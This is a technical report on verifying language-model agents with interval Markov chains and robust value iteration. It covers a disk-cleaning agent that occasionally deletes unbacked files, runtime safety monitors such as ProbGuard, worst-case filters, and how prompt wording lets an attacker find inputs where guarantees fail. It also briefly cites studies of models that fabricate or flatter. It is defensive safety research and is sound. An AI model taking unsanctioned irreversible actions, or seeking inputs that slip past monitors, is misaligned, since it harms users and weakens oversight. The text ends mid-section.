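# Verifying a language-model agent whose action probabilities are known only as intervals

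## What is verified, and why a single probability is not enough

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system with random behaviour will do something specific, such as lose a message or damage itself. An engineer models the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and a program called a model checker calculates the answer from that model. Simulation estimates the same probability by running the system many times and counting how often the event occurs. A model checker accounts for all possible runs together, so it can handle events too rare to appear in a test.

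Researchers have recently started to apply these methods to language-model agents. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly reads a description of the situation, writes an action (usually a call to a software tool) and receives the result. Some actions are irreversible, so we want to know the probability that the agent ever takes one. Calculating it requires the probability of each action in each situation, which we know only roughly for a language model. One response is robust verification, which gives each of these probabilities a lower and an upper limit, then computes the lowest and highest chance of harm that the limits allow.

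### Decision processes, policies and chains

The Markov decision process is the usual model of an environment in which an agent acts. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) defines it as a finite set of states $S$ with an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions, a transition function $Tr$, a reward function, and labels that attach facts such as "unsafe" to states. $Tr(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Rewards matter for training but can be left out of the safety question.

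Engineers often write such a model in the language of PRISM, one of the two best-known model checkers (the other is Storm). In this language, a state is an assignment of values to variables, and each action has a guard, a condition on the variables that determines in which states the action is available (*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, 2026). For an agent that manages files, one variable might record whether a backup exists.

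The decision process defines which actions are available in each state, and a policy determines how the agent chooses among them. A language-model agent's policy consists of the model, the prompt template that turns a state into text, and the parser that turns the model's output into an action. Changing any of these gives a different policy. Because the model samples its output, the policy is random, and it picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The probabilities of all the actions available in $s$ form the action distribution in that state.

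This notation assumes that the policy is memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) also covers policies that depend on the whole history, but the combined model then has infinitely many states. An agent that carries its full transcript in the prompt may not be memoryless, so the choice of states matters.

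Put a memoryless policy into a decision process and the choices disappear. What remains is a Markov chain, in which each state has exactly one distribution over next states:

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\; Tr(s,a,s')$$

To get the probability that the chain moves to $s'$, we multiply, for each action, the chance that the policy picks it by the chance that it leads to $s'$, and add the products. In Gross and Spieker's grid-world example, the policy picks UP in position A with probability 0.3, and UP leads from A to position B with probability 0.2. No other action that the policy uses in A leads to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

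### The safety question, and an agent that clears disk space

The chance that a chain ever enters a given set of states is its reachability probability. Logicians have a notation for limits on it, probabilistic computation tree logic or PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994. The requirement that the chance of harm be at most one in a hundred looks like this:

$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\,F\ \mathit{unsafe}\,]$$

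$F$ means "at some future point", and the variant $F_{\le k}$ means "within $k$ steps". The formula is either true or false for a given chain. Replacing the limit with a question mark gives the query $P_{=?}[F\ \mathit{unsafe}]$, which returns the probability itself. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies the same operator to harmful text from language models.

Now take an agent with the job of clearing disk space. At each step it does one of three things. With probability 0.90 it continues with some harmless piece of work, such as emptying a cache, and faces the same decision again. With probability 0.098 it declares the job finished. And with probability 0.002 it deletes a file that has no backup, which is the unsafe event. Let $p$ be the chance that it ever makes such a deletion. It can do so at once, or continue and be back where it started, so

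$$p = 0.002 + 0.90\,p, \qquad p = \frac{0.002}{0.002+0.098} = 0.02.$$

An action with probability 0.002 at each step has probability 0.02 per job, because the agent makes the decision ten times on average before it stops. This exceeds the required maximum of 0.01. With a limit of $k$ steps, the probability is $0.02\,(1-0.9^k)$, or about 0.0094 for six steps and 0.0104 for seven, so an operator who stopped the agent after six steps would meet the requirement.

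Two shortcuts avoid working with the action probabilities, and both fail badly here. The first is to follow only the most likely action in each state. This agent's most likely action is always to continue, so the check would report a deletion probability of zero. Gross and Spieker found a real case of this failure in policies they had trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall under falling objects, the chain built from only the most likely actions had 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0.0, while the chain built from every action the policy might take had 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1.0. The shortcut happened to give the right answer in their three other measurements, which is perhaps more worrying, because its output alone doesn't show when it is wrong.

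The other way is to ignore the policy and assume the agent always makes the worst possible choice. If the agent may delete the file, this check assumes it does, so the bound is 1. Gross and Spieker also ran this check on a task about dodging moving obstacles. It gave a collision probability of 1.0 within 100 steps, while the trained policy's actual probability was 0.84. The action probabilities are therefore useful if they can be obtained.

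### What makes the numbers uncertain

The figure of 0.02 follows exactly from 0.90, 0.098 and 0.002, so any error in it comes from those three inputs. If the deletion probability is really 0.004 and the finishing probability is 0.096, the answer doubles to 0.04. It also doubles if the deletion probability is still 0.002 but the agent continues with probability 0.95 and finishes with probability 0.048. An error in the probability of a harmless action can therefore distort the answer as much as an error in the deletion probability, because it changes how many chances the agent gets to delete.

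Several quite different things can make the inputs wrong.

A finite sample can miss a rare action. If the agent's true probability of deletion is 0.002 and a tester puts the same decision to it 500 times, there is a 37% chance that the tester never sees a deletion. Seeing no deletions also doesn't show that deletion is impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a standard confidence interval cannot rule out a transition, however often it fails to appear, unless one assumes some minimum probability for every transition that exists.

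Someone with access to the model's internals can compute the probability of an output without sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But too many different strings can mean "delete the file" for anyone to list them all. The unexplored mass is the total probability of the strings that a search has not yet classified. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, searched the outputs of a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps. By default, their search sets aside any token with a probability below 0.5%. This saves computation, but the search would miss a deletion whose first token has probability 0.2%. A version of their model with 100% accuracy on test data still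 put over 9% of its probability on outputs that the standard test never produces, because that test always takes the likeliest token.

Numerical noise is a smaller problem. Computers round when they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. On a shared server, that order can change with the other requests being processed at the same time, so the same prompt can yield slightly different probabilities on different runs.

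The wording of the prompt can also change an action's probability. An engineer would treat two descriptions of the same nearly full disk as one state, but they are different inputs to the model. The prompt range is the span from the smallest to the largest probability that an action gets over a set of such prompts. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), in which language models propose candidate programs, gives some indirect evidence of its size. Across every combination of four prompts and six temperatures (the temperature sets how randomly a model samples), the accuracy of the whole method varied by 0.18 for one model, by 0.15 for another and by 0.07 to 0.12 for the rest. No prompt was best for every model. These figures are accuracies rather than action probabilities, and they mix the effects of wording and temperature. With about 100 problems per setting, a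 few hundredths of the variation are also sampling noise. Still, a safety requirement of 0.01 leaves little room for shifts close to that size.

Finally, the model itself can change, because providers replace it and operators fine-tune it or adjust its settings. A small adjustment can greatly change one quantity and barely affect another. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared language models playing simple card games at temperatures 0 and 0.2. Measures of the models' beliefs moved by at most 0.044, but in Kuhn poker the "state-blind share" of one model, OLMo (roughly, how far its play ignores the state of the game), went from 1.00 to 0.00.

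More samples help with the first of these problems, and a longer search helps with the second. Neither helps with a prompt that nobody tried or a model created after the test. Each of these problems can be expressed as a probability interval, which is a lower and an upper bound on one action's probability in one state. A Markov chain with intervals in place of exact probabilities is called an interval Markov chain. By convention, an imagined opponent called nature picks the values inside the intervals. Robust value iteration, a repeated calculation over the states, computes the worst result that nature's choices can produce.

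### Three kinds of guarantee

Intervals with different origins support different promises, and a final figure such as "at most 0.03" hides the difference.

Some intervals are certain to contain the true probability. Suppose a search has found strings that mean deletion with a total probability of 0.0015, and 0.001 of the probability remains unexplored. The deletion probability then lies between 0.0015 and 0.0025, since at worst every unexplored string means deletion. Spieker and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for their models. They also warn that failing to find a violation does not certify that none exists, so a safety argument has to use the upper end of the interval. The interval is certain only for one set of weights, one temperature and one exact prompt.

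Intervals estimated from samples hold only with a stated confidence. In the usual construction, set out in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), the tester picks an overall error probability $\delta$ and divides it equally among all the transition probabilities in the model. The true model then lies inside the intervals with probability at least $1-\delta$. The disk agent has three action probabilities to estimate, so with $\delta = 0.05$ each interval must hold with a confidence of about 98.3%. A result such as "with 95% confidence, the chance of a deletion is at most 0.03" therefore contains two probabilities that are easy to mix up. The 0.03 is a bound on the chance that the agent makes a deletion on a job, while the 95% is the confidence that sampling gives intervals containing the true model.

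A property can also hold for most prompts and fail for the others. Spieker and colleagues compute a similar measure called coverage, the fraction of inputs for which a property holds with at least a chosen probability. Their manufacturing model has only 7,840 possible inputs, few enough to list. Nobody can list all the ways of describing a nearly full disk, so for an agent the fraction has to be estimated from a sample of prompts and needs a confidence level. Coverage also doesn't limit the chance of failure on the remaining prompts. If the chance of deletion is below 0.03 on 95% of prompts, it could still be as high as 1 on the other 5%, and an attacker who can influence the prompt will look for one of those.

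### What the model will do, and whether it is right

A separate literature also attaches lower and upper probabilities to language models, and it is easily confused with the subject of this report. It comes mostly from work on "credal sets", which are sets of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution when the evidence does not determine one.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tune one language model in several ways on the same data. Each version gives every candidate answer a probability, and the smallest and largest probabilities an answer receives become its lower and upper probabilities. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every rival. Otherwise, it returns the set of answers not ruled out. It committed on 73–91% of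 multiple-choice questions and was right on 89–98% of those.

Random-set models get their intervals another way, by giving probability to groups of answers. In an example from *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a classifier gives 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to answer C, and 0.8 to "B or C" without dividing it. Answer C then has a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.9. The width of 0.8 represents ignorance due to limited training data, not how often the classifier will pick C. To choose an answer, the classifier divides the shared probability equally and takes the option with the highest total, so it makes the same choice every time it sees the question.

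A verifier needs the agent's action distribution, which is separate from how well the model judges files. In the disk example, an engineer may know exactly that the agent deletes with probability 0.002, even if the model is hopeless at judging which files matter. A model may also have excellent judgement about files and be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, when nobody has measured its action distribution.

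The two overlap in places. Manchingal and colleagues add the unexplored mass to their upper bounds for open-ended answers, just as a verifier would. An operator who expects to fine-tune the agent again and wants a bound that still holds afterward could also use their spread over fine-tuned versions as a probability interval. But these models are mostly meant for deciding when to answer.

### From interval chains to language models

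Verification with intervals is much older than language models. Suilen and colleagues trace it to interval Markov chains in formal verification and to bounded-parameter Markov decision processes in artificial intelligence. Givan, Leach and Dean proposed the latter, whose transition probabilities are intervals. The motive was the same as it is today. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) points out that transition probabilities come from approximate models or from data, and that exact values are unrealistic in either case. Earlier results relied on discounting, which gives later events less weight and guarantees that the calculation converges. A probability of harm cannot be discounted, but Wu and Koutsoukos proved that the calculation converges without discounting, in a number of steps polynomial in the size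 of the model.

In that work the uncertainty is in the environment. In 2022, Bacci and Parker moved it to the policy, for neural networks that control physical systems. Their method, as Gross and Spieker describe it, groups infinitely many states into regions. The network's action probabilities vary within a region, so the method uses intervals that cover all their values there. It does not scale well to networks with many layers. Gross and Spieker's own method only queries the network, so it works for networks of any size, but it goes back to single probabilities. This loses little for their policies, because a network that chooses between three moves outputs three probabilities. A language model outputs strings, which makes intervals necessary again.

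Researchers began applying model checkers to language models in 2025. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) dealt with generated text, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) let a language model choose the actions in a decision process and checked the resulting Markov chain with Storm. Such work is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe agent behaviour and found only one with a probabilistic foundation, ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's runs and warns of likely violations. The review names one more outside the 38, AgentGuard, which learns a decision process while the agent runs. This count is somewhat too low, because the review's table omits the 2025 study that used Storm, and a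 repeat of the search in September 2026 found ten relevant papers that the first search had missed. A correction of that size would still leave few probabilistic studies.

Three papers from 2026 come close to the method needed here, but none gives a worst-case analysis of the agent's own action probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to agents' recorded runs and reports intervals for its entries, but these intervals describe the spread of the estimates, not what an opponent could do by choosing probabilities within them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes worst-case bounds on the chance that an agent violates a security rule, but its intervals apply to the tools around the model, such as a detector of personal data that sometimes fails.

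*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) is the closest match. It estimates from logs how the environment responds to each tool call, puts confidence sets around the estimates, and uses robust value iteration to bound the chance of irreversible harm. It treats the language model as a worst-case adversary that can choose any action a filter permits. The paper reasonably argues that operators replace the model every few months, and a guarantee tied to one model no longer holds once that model is replaced. In its tests, seven controllers running under the filter produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The drawback is the same as in the disk example. If deletion is permitted and certain to succeed, a worst-case agent deletes, so the filter has to forbid deletion. A bound that used the action probabilities could distinguish an agent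 that deletes in one job out of fifty from one that deletes in one out of a million.

Methods for the solving step already exist. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents Storm's support for interval decision processes in a tutorial, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the theory from reachability to much richer requirements. The other parts of the procedure also exist, but as of early December 2026 no public preprint appears to combine them for a language model by bounding its action probabilities in each state, allowing for other wordings of the prompt, and computing the highest chance of harm that remains. Unpublished or industrial work may do so.

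## Choosing states and actions the guarantee can rest on

A model checker works on a finite list of states, while a language model reads and writes text, so the prompt template and the parser have to translate between the two. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb write the resulting policy as

$$\pi(s) = O\big(f(I(s))\big),$$

where $I$ is the prompt template, $f$ the language model and $O$ the parser. One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with a goal in one corner and four holes. The state is the agent's position, a number from 0 to 15. The prompt explains the grid, lists the holes, gives the position and asks for one word: LEFT, DOWN, RIGHT or UP. The agent moves the way it chose with probability 0.33 and otherwise slides to one side.

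The program that builds the Markov chain starts in the initial state. It sends the prompt, parses the reply, looks up which states that action can lead to, and puts them in a queue. Then it takes the next state from the queue and does the same. When the queue is empty, the chain contains exactly the states the policy can reach. This can save a lot of work. A stock-market task from the same collection has 14,551 states in the version Gross used for *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, but the largest chain any of the 2025 language models produced on it had 691.

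Much of this saving disappears when intervals replace single actions. The program must follow every action whose upper bound is above zero, which could be every available action while some output strings remain unclassified. The chain then grows towards the full environment.

The disk-clearing agent could write endlessly many commands, so the parser also has to group them into actions by their effects. Two commands can count as the same action only if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Deleting a file that has a backup and deleting one that has none are therefore different actions, even if the commands differ by only one letter. If the parser can't determine whether the file has a backup, the cautious choice is to treat the command as deleting a file that has none.

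### Replies that contain no usable action

Some replies contain no action. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps and found unreadable turns in 21% of the runs, more often in the longer ones. The nine included older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current agents may well do better. But even a small share of unreadable replies is large compared with a deletion probability of 0.002.

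When it can't read a reply, the parser that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb describe either falls back on a preset action or raises an error. A verifier should model what the deployed program does, because this choice changes the result. Suppose 5% of the disk agent's replies are unreadable and the other 95% split as before, into 0.855 for continuing, 0.0931 for finishing and 0.0019 for deleting. If the program asks again until it gets a readable reply, the chance of a deletion per job is still 0.02. If it ends the job at the first unreadable reply, the chance falls to 0.0019/0.145, or about 0.013. If the verifier doesn't know what the program does and counts every unreadable reply as a deletion, the bound rises to 0.36. If the program asks again with the failed reply still in the prompt, the second attempt starts from a different text and can have different probabilities.

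A reply can also name a real action that the current state doesn't allow. The stock-market prompt tells the model that any illegal order counts as HOLD. The 2026 paper by Gross instead replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. That is harmless in a grid world, but with actions named "continue", "delete" and "finish", it would turn an unavailable "continue" into a deletion.

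### Results for five small models

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb tested five small open models on a single ordinary computer. Besides Frozen Lake, the tasks were driving a taxi without running out of fuel and trading without going bankrupt. For each task, they also checked a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
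| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B version | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained baseline | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The baseline's 0.18 on Frozen Lake is close to the result of the best policy for reaching the goal. Gross later computed that no policy can reach the goal with a probability above 0.822, so even an agent that maximizes this probability falls in about 18% of the time.

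Mistral's 0 is actually the worse result, because its agent never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which fits only an agent that chooses UP in every cell of the top row. The edge of the grid blocks the upward move and the ice only slides the agent left or right, so it stays in the top row forever and never falls into a hole. The zeros in the last column need the same suspicion, because a trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt. A simple remedy is to have the model checker compute the chance that the agent finishes its task as well as the chance of harm.

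The taxi column also has problems. The prompt gives only the position and the fuel level and offers only the four moves, so the language models could not pick up a passenger. DeepSeek-R1 also produced two invalid actions in a chain of six states, and the parser's fallback may partly explain the model's perfect score.

These scores come from small 2025 models and are weak evidence of what language models can do now. In Gross's 2026 experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote the weights of small neural networks for Frozen Lake and two other tasks, and the first network reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs. Writing weights is a different task from choosing each move as it comes, but the result shows that newer models can work out a good strategy for Frozen Lake.

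The run times matter more for the method. Nearly all the time went on generating text. Most models needed under 15 seconds for Frozen Lake, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed 15,276 seconds (over four hours) for 17 states. It was also the model that ran out of time on the stock market. These runs used one reply per state, whereas estimating a small probability by sampling takes hundreds or thousands of replies.

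They used one reply per state because Ollama, the software that ran the models, gave no access to next-token probabilities. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, then verified the resulting deterministic policy. The answer is exact for that policy but can be badly off for an agent that samples afresh at each step. With a fixed seed, the disk agent would repeat its reply whenever it saw the same prompt, so it would continue forever on 90% of seeds, finish at once on 9.8%, and delete at once on 0.2%. Averaging the results over thousands of seeds would still give a probability of deletion of 0.002, a tenth of the true 0.02. A fixed seed also doesn't guarantee repeatable replies on a shared server, which is why Gross ran each 2026 experiment three times.

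### Learning the states from recorded runs

All of this assumes that someone has written a model of the environment, which is easy for a grid but hard for a kitchen or a company's network. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from recordings of the agent instead. An expert chooses a few true-or-false statements, called predicates, that matter for safety. For a household robot these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away longer than allowed". A state records which predicates are true, so three predicates give at most eight states. ProbGuard translates each recording into a sequence of states and counts how often one follows another. In an example from the paper, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 recorded steps with the agent in the kitchen, which gives that transition a probability of about 0.17.

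Transitions that never appear in the recordings would otherwise get probability zero, so ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. With few recordings, these additions strongly affect the estimates. If a state has three possible successors and the agent has passed through it 30 times, a successor that it never reached gets 1/33, or 0.03. For the disk agent's deletions, that would be fifteen times too high. The error is on the safe side, but the estimate would reflect the imaginary observation rather than any recorded deletion.

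While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the chance of staying safe from the current state and steps in when it falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it on a household agent driven by GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent as soon as the predicted chance of safety fell below 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also cut completed tasks to 10.4%. Warning the agent in its prompt worked better overall, with unsafe behaviour in 14.1% of cases and 47.7% of tasks completed.

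ProbGuard was also tested on a driving simulator whose driver is not a language model. It gave no false alarms in safe drives with a threshold of 0.3, but a false alarm in every safe drive with 0.7. A monitor with rough probabilities can still be useful because the operator can tune the threshold until the alarms come at sensible moments, but a guarantee has no threshold to tune, so its probabilities must be right. Thirty runs per task are also far fewer than the 530 or more that the paper's own analysis requires for certifying the household chains.

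Another drawback of ProbGuard's chain for interval verification is that the 0.17 for the stove combines the agent's decision to turn it on with how the kitchen responds. Getting an interval for the agent's part alone requires recording the actions separately. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by learning a Markov decision process from execution logs, using decision trees instead of an expert to choose the predicates.

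Predicates chosen in advance can miss something that affects what the agent does next. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, instead defined states by the agent's later behaviour. They recorded a language-model agent as it tried to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, 20 times each. Another language-model step replaced every command and its result with a short category, such as "checked privileges, found a weakness". A learning algorithm called Alergia then arranged the runs as a tree and merged branches whose continuations looked alike. Two moments with the same label stay separate if the agent behaves differently after them, so the states can carry some of the history. Rare events are again the weak point, because 20 runs are almost never enough to detect that one branch leads to a deletion slightly more often than another, and the algorithm will merge them.

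### Does the next action depend only on the state?

The Markov assumption is doubtful for any agent that keeps a transcript in its prompt, because the language model conditions on the whole transcript. Wang and colleagues name this as a main threat to their results and note that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover it. More recordings make the learned probabilities more precise, but they don't bring the states any closer to satisfying the assumption.

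One can test the assumption to some extent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares two chains fitted to the same recordings: a first-order chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and a second-order chain, in which it also depends on the one before. A second-order chain always fits at least as well because it has more free parameters, so the comparison charges for them:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1).$$

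Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, and $k$ is the number of free parameters. A positive value favours the first-order chain. On 15 sets of artificial runs with second-order memory, this test rejected the first-order chain every time, while a check that compared only how long successful runs took never rejected it. A first-order chain can therefore reproduce the timing of success quite well even when the runs have second-order memory.

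Those experiments used only synthetic recordings, so they show that the test works but not whether real agents pass it. The test would also be less reliable for the rare events that matter most here. A deletion that occurs once in 500 decisions contributes almost nothing to the likelihood, so an earlier error could make it ten times as likely and a set of recordings of ordinary size would probably not reveal the increase.

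Evidence from real models suggests that history matters. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, held long conversations with language models and noted in each turn whether the model refused, made something up or flattered the user. For each behaviour, they added the probability that it continues once present to the probability that it stays absent once absent. If history had no effect, this sum would be 1. It averaged 1.31 and was highest for refusals. On one set of harmful questions, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and about 30% of the time after an answer. I would not attribute the whole gap to history, because similar questions followed one another in these conversations, and a model that refuses one question about poisons will tend to refuse the next one anyway.

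*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence because it compares contexts with and without failed attempts at a problem. Across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks, the failed attempts lowered performance by 10–20%, and the new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old mistakes. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) gives some evidence the other way. It examines models trained to solve puzzles with the full history in view. They still scored 39.2 on sudoku when given only the current board, but 0 when given only the history. So a model can learn to rely mainly on the current state when that state contains everything it needs, but relying "mainly" on it is a weak assurance when the chance of harm must be at most 0.01.

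Averaging over tasks can also obscure whether an agent's chance of failure depends on its history. The simplest Markov model of an agent has a single working state and a constant chance of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this model roughly fits the data on how success falls with task length, but has since concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot determine whether the rate changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 10% per step and the other half 1%. The average rate is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most runs of the harder tasks have failed, and the average rate among the surviving runs is 2.2%, although the rate has not changed in any single task.

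Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which all the runs of a task succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets. Something about the task other than its length affects the outcome, and a verifier who pools different tasks into one chain will average over it. Mittal found that accuracy per step fell within runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents in those runs rarely recovered from a first error, so a state variable that records whether the agent has already made an error might account for much of the fall.

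### Intervals that cover every history

Intervals offer a way to keep a small set of states without assuming that the agent has no memory. Let $h$ be a history that ends in state $s$, and suppose that the agent's true probability of each action after $h$ lies inside the interval for that action in $s$. If this holds for every possible history, the worst-case bound also holds for the real agent. To see why, let $V_k(s)$ be the worst chance of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, $V_0(s)$ is 0 for every other state, and from those states

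$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{p}\ \sum_a p(a) \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\,V_k(s'),$$

where $p$ ranges over the action distributions that the intervals allow. With no steps left, the real agent's risk equals $V_0(s)$. Now assume that its risk over $k$ steps never exceeds $V_k$, whatever the history. With one more step to go, it picks its action from some distribution inside the intervals, and the maximum already allows for that distribution. Its risk over $k+1$ steps is therefore at most $V_{k+1}(s)$. The argument does require the environment to respond to the current state and action alone. If it doesn't, its probabilities need intervals too.

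Sample counts can't replace such intervals, because the counts estimate an average over the sampled histories. Suppose harm requires three errors in a row, and an agent's history fixes its error rate for the whole run, at 0 in half of histories and 0.02 in the other half. A tester who pools the samples finds a rate of 0.01 and computes a risk of $0.01^3$, or 1 in a million. The true risk is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02^3$, or 4 in a million. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the general inequality that when repeated trials share a hidden condition, the chance that they all have a given outcome is at least as high as the average rate implies. The interval from 0 to 0.02 gives a bound of 8 in a million, which is loose but correct.

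Recording in the state whether the agent has just made an error would also have fixed this. The rate estimated from the samples after an error would then be 0.02, since only the worse histories contain errors, and the chain would give $0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.02$, or 4 in a million.

When a single error is enough for harm, the average error rate overstates this agent's risk instead. Over 100 decisions, a rate of 0.01 implies a 63% chance of at least one error, while the true chance is 43%. But if an operator's jobs all produce the worse kind of history, the chance is 87%, and the average understates the risk.

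Covering every history is the hard part, and the surest way to do it is to keep history out of the agent's prompt. If the program writes a fresh prompt from the state variables at each step and discards the transcript, each state has only one prompt (ignoring alternative wordings). This changes the agent, so the operator must deploy the version that the verifier checked. It may also change how well the agent works. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B did better the fewer recent turns its prompt included, because the prompt then contained fewer of its own mistakes, but the task needed no older information. Mittal's agents got worse faster with a shortened context, apparently because they lost intermediate work that they still needed. The state variables therefore have to contain whatever the task requires. Keeping the last few turns is a compromise, but those turns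 then become part of the state. With three actions and a window of four turns, each original state splits into as many as 81, before counting the different texts that the tools might return.

If an agent must keep its full transcript, a tester can only sample the possible histories, and an interval wide enough for those histories may be too narrow for others. The operator could still protect against dangerous actions such as deletions by having the program ask the model again before each one, in a fresh prompt that contains only the state variables, and proceed only if the model approves. The chance of a deletion at any step is then at most the chance of approval, whatever the transcript contains. If the chance of approval is never above 0.001, a ten-step job has at most a 0.01 chance of an unsafe deletion.

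## Reading intervals from the model's logits

Once the states are fixed, the verifier needs a probability interval for each action the agent might take in each state. Anyone who can run the model's weights can calculate these intervals instead of estimating them from samples. The calculation usually gives intervals rather than exact probabilities because a search over the model's possible outputs leaves some of the probability unexplored.

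### The distribution to verify

Given a prompt and the beginning of a reply, a language model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. Computing them once is a forward pass. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. A temperature below 1 enlarges these differences and shifts probability toward the most likely tokens.

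Many operators also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

These settings can determine whether an agent meets its requirement. Suppose the disk agent answers with a single token, and at temperature 1 it continues with probability 0.90, finishes with 0.098 and deletes with 0.002. Its chance of deleting during a job is then 0.02. At temperature 0.7, the three probabilities become about 0.959, 0.040 and 0.00016, and the chance per job falls to 0.0038. At temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.99, the agent never deletes, because continuing and finishing have a combined probability of 0.998.

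Truncation can also make a deletion more likely, because the rescaling raises the probability of every token that survives. A real command has several tokens, so these increases multiply. If each of five steps discards 5% of the probability but keeps the command's next token, the whole command becomes 29% more likely. The verifier therefore has to apply the deployed temperature and cut-offs at every token, exactly as the agent's program does.

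### An action is a set of strings

The parser from the previous section, $O$, maps each reply to an action. The probability of an action is the sum over all replies that the parser maps to it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{y\,:\,O(y)=a}\ \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} q\big(y_i \mid I(s),\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big).$$

Here $I(s)$ is the prompt for state $s$, and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the reply, including the special token that ends it.

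The sum for "delete the report" includes the probabilities of `rm report.txt`, `rm ./report.txt`, `unlink report.txt`, a line of Python with the same effect, and any of these preceded by a remark that the parser skips. It also includes the different ways of splitting the same text into tokens. For example, "delete" might be a single token or "del" followed by "ete". The parser receives the same text either way, but the model gives each split its own probability. A tester who looks up the model's probability for one command normally gets the figure for one string in its standard split. That figure is a lower bound on the probability of the action and may be far below it.

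### Bounding the sum with a partial search

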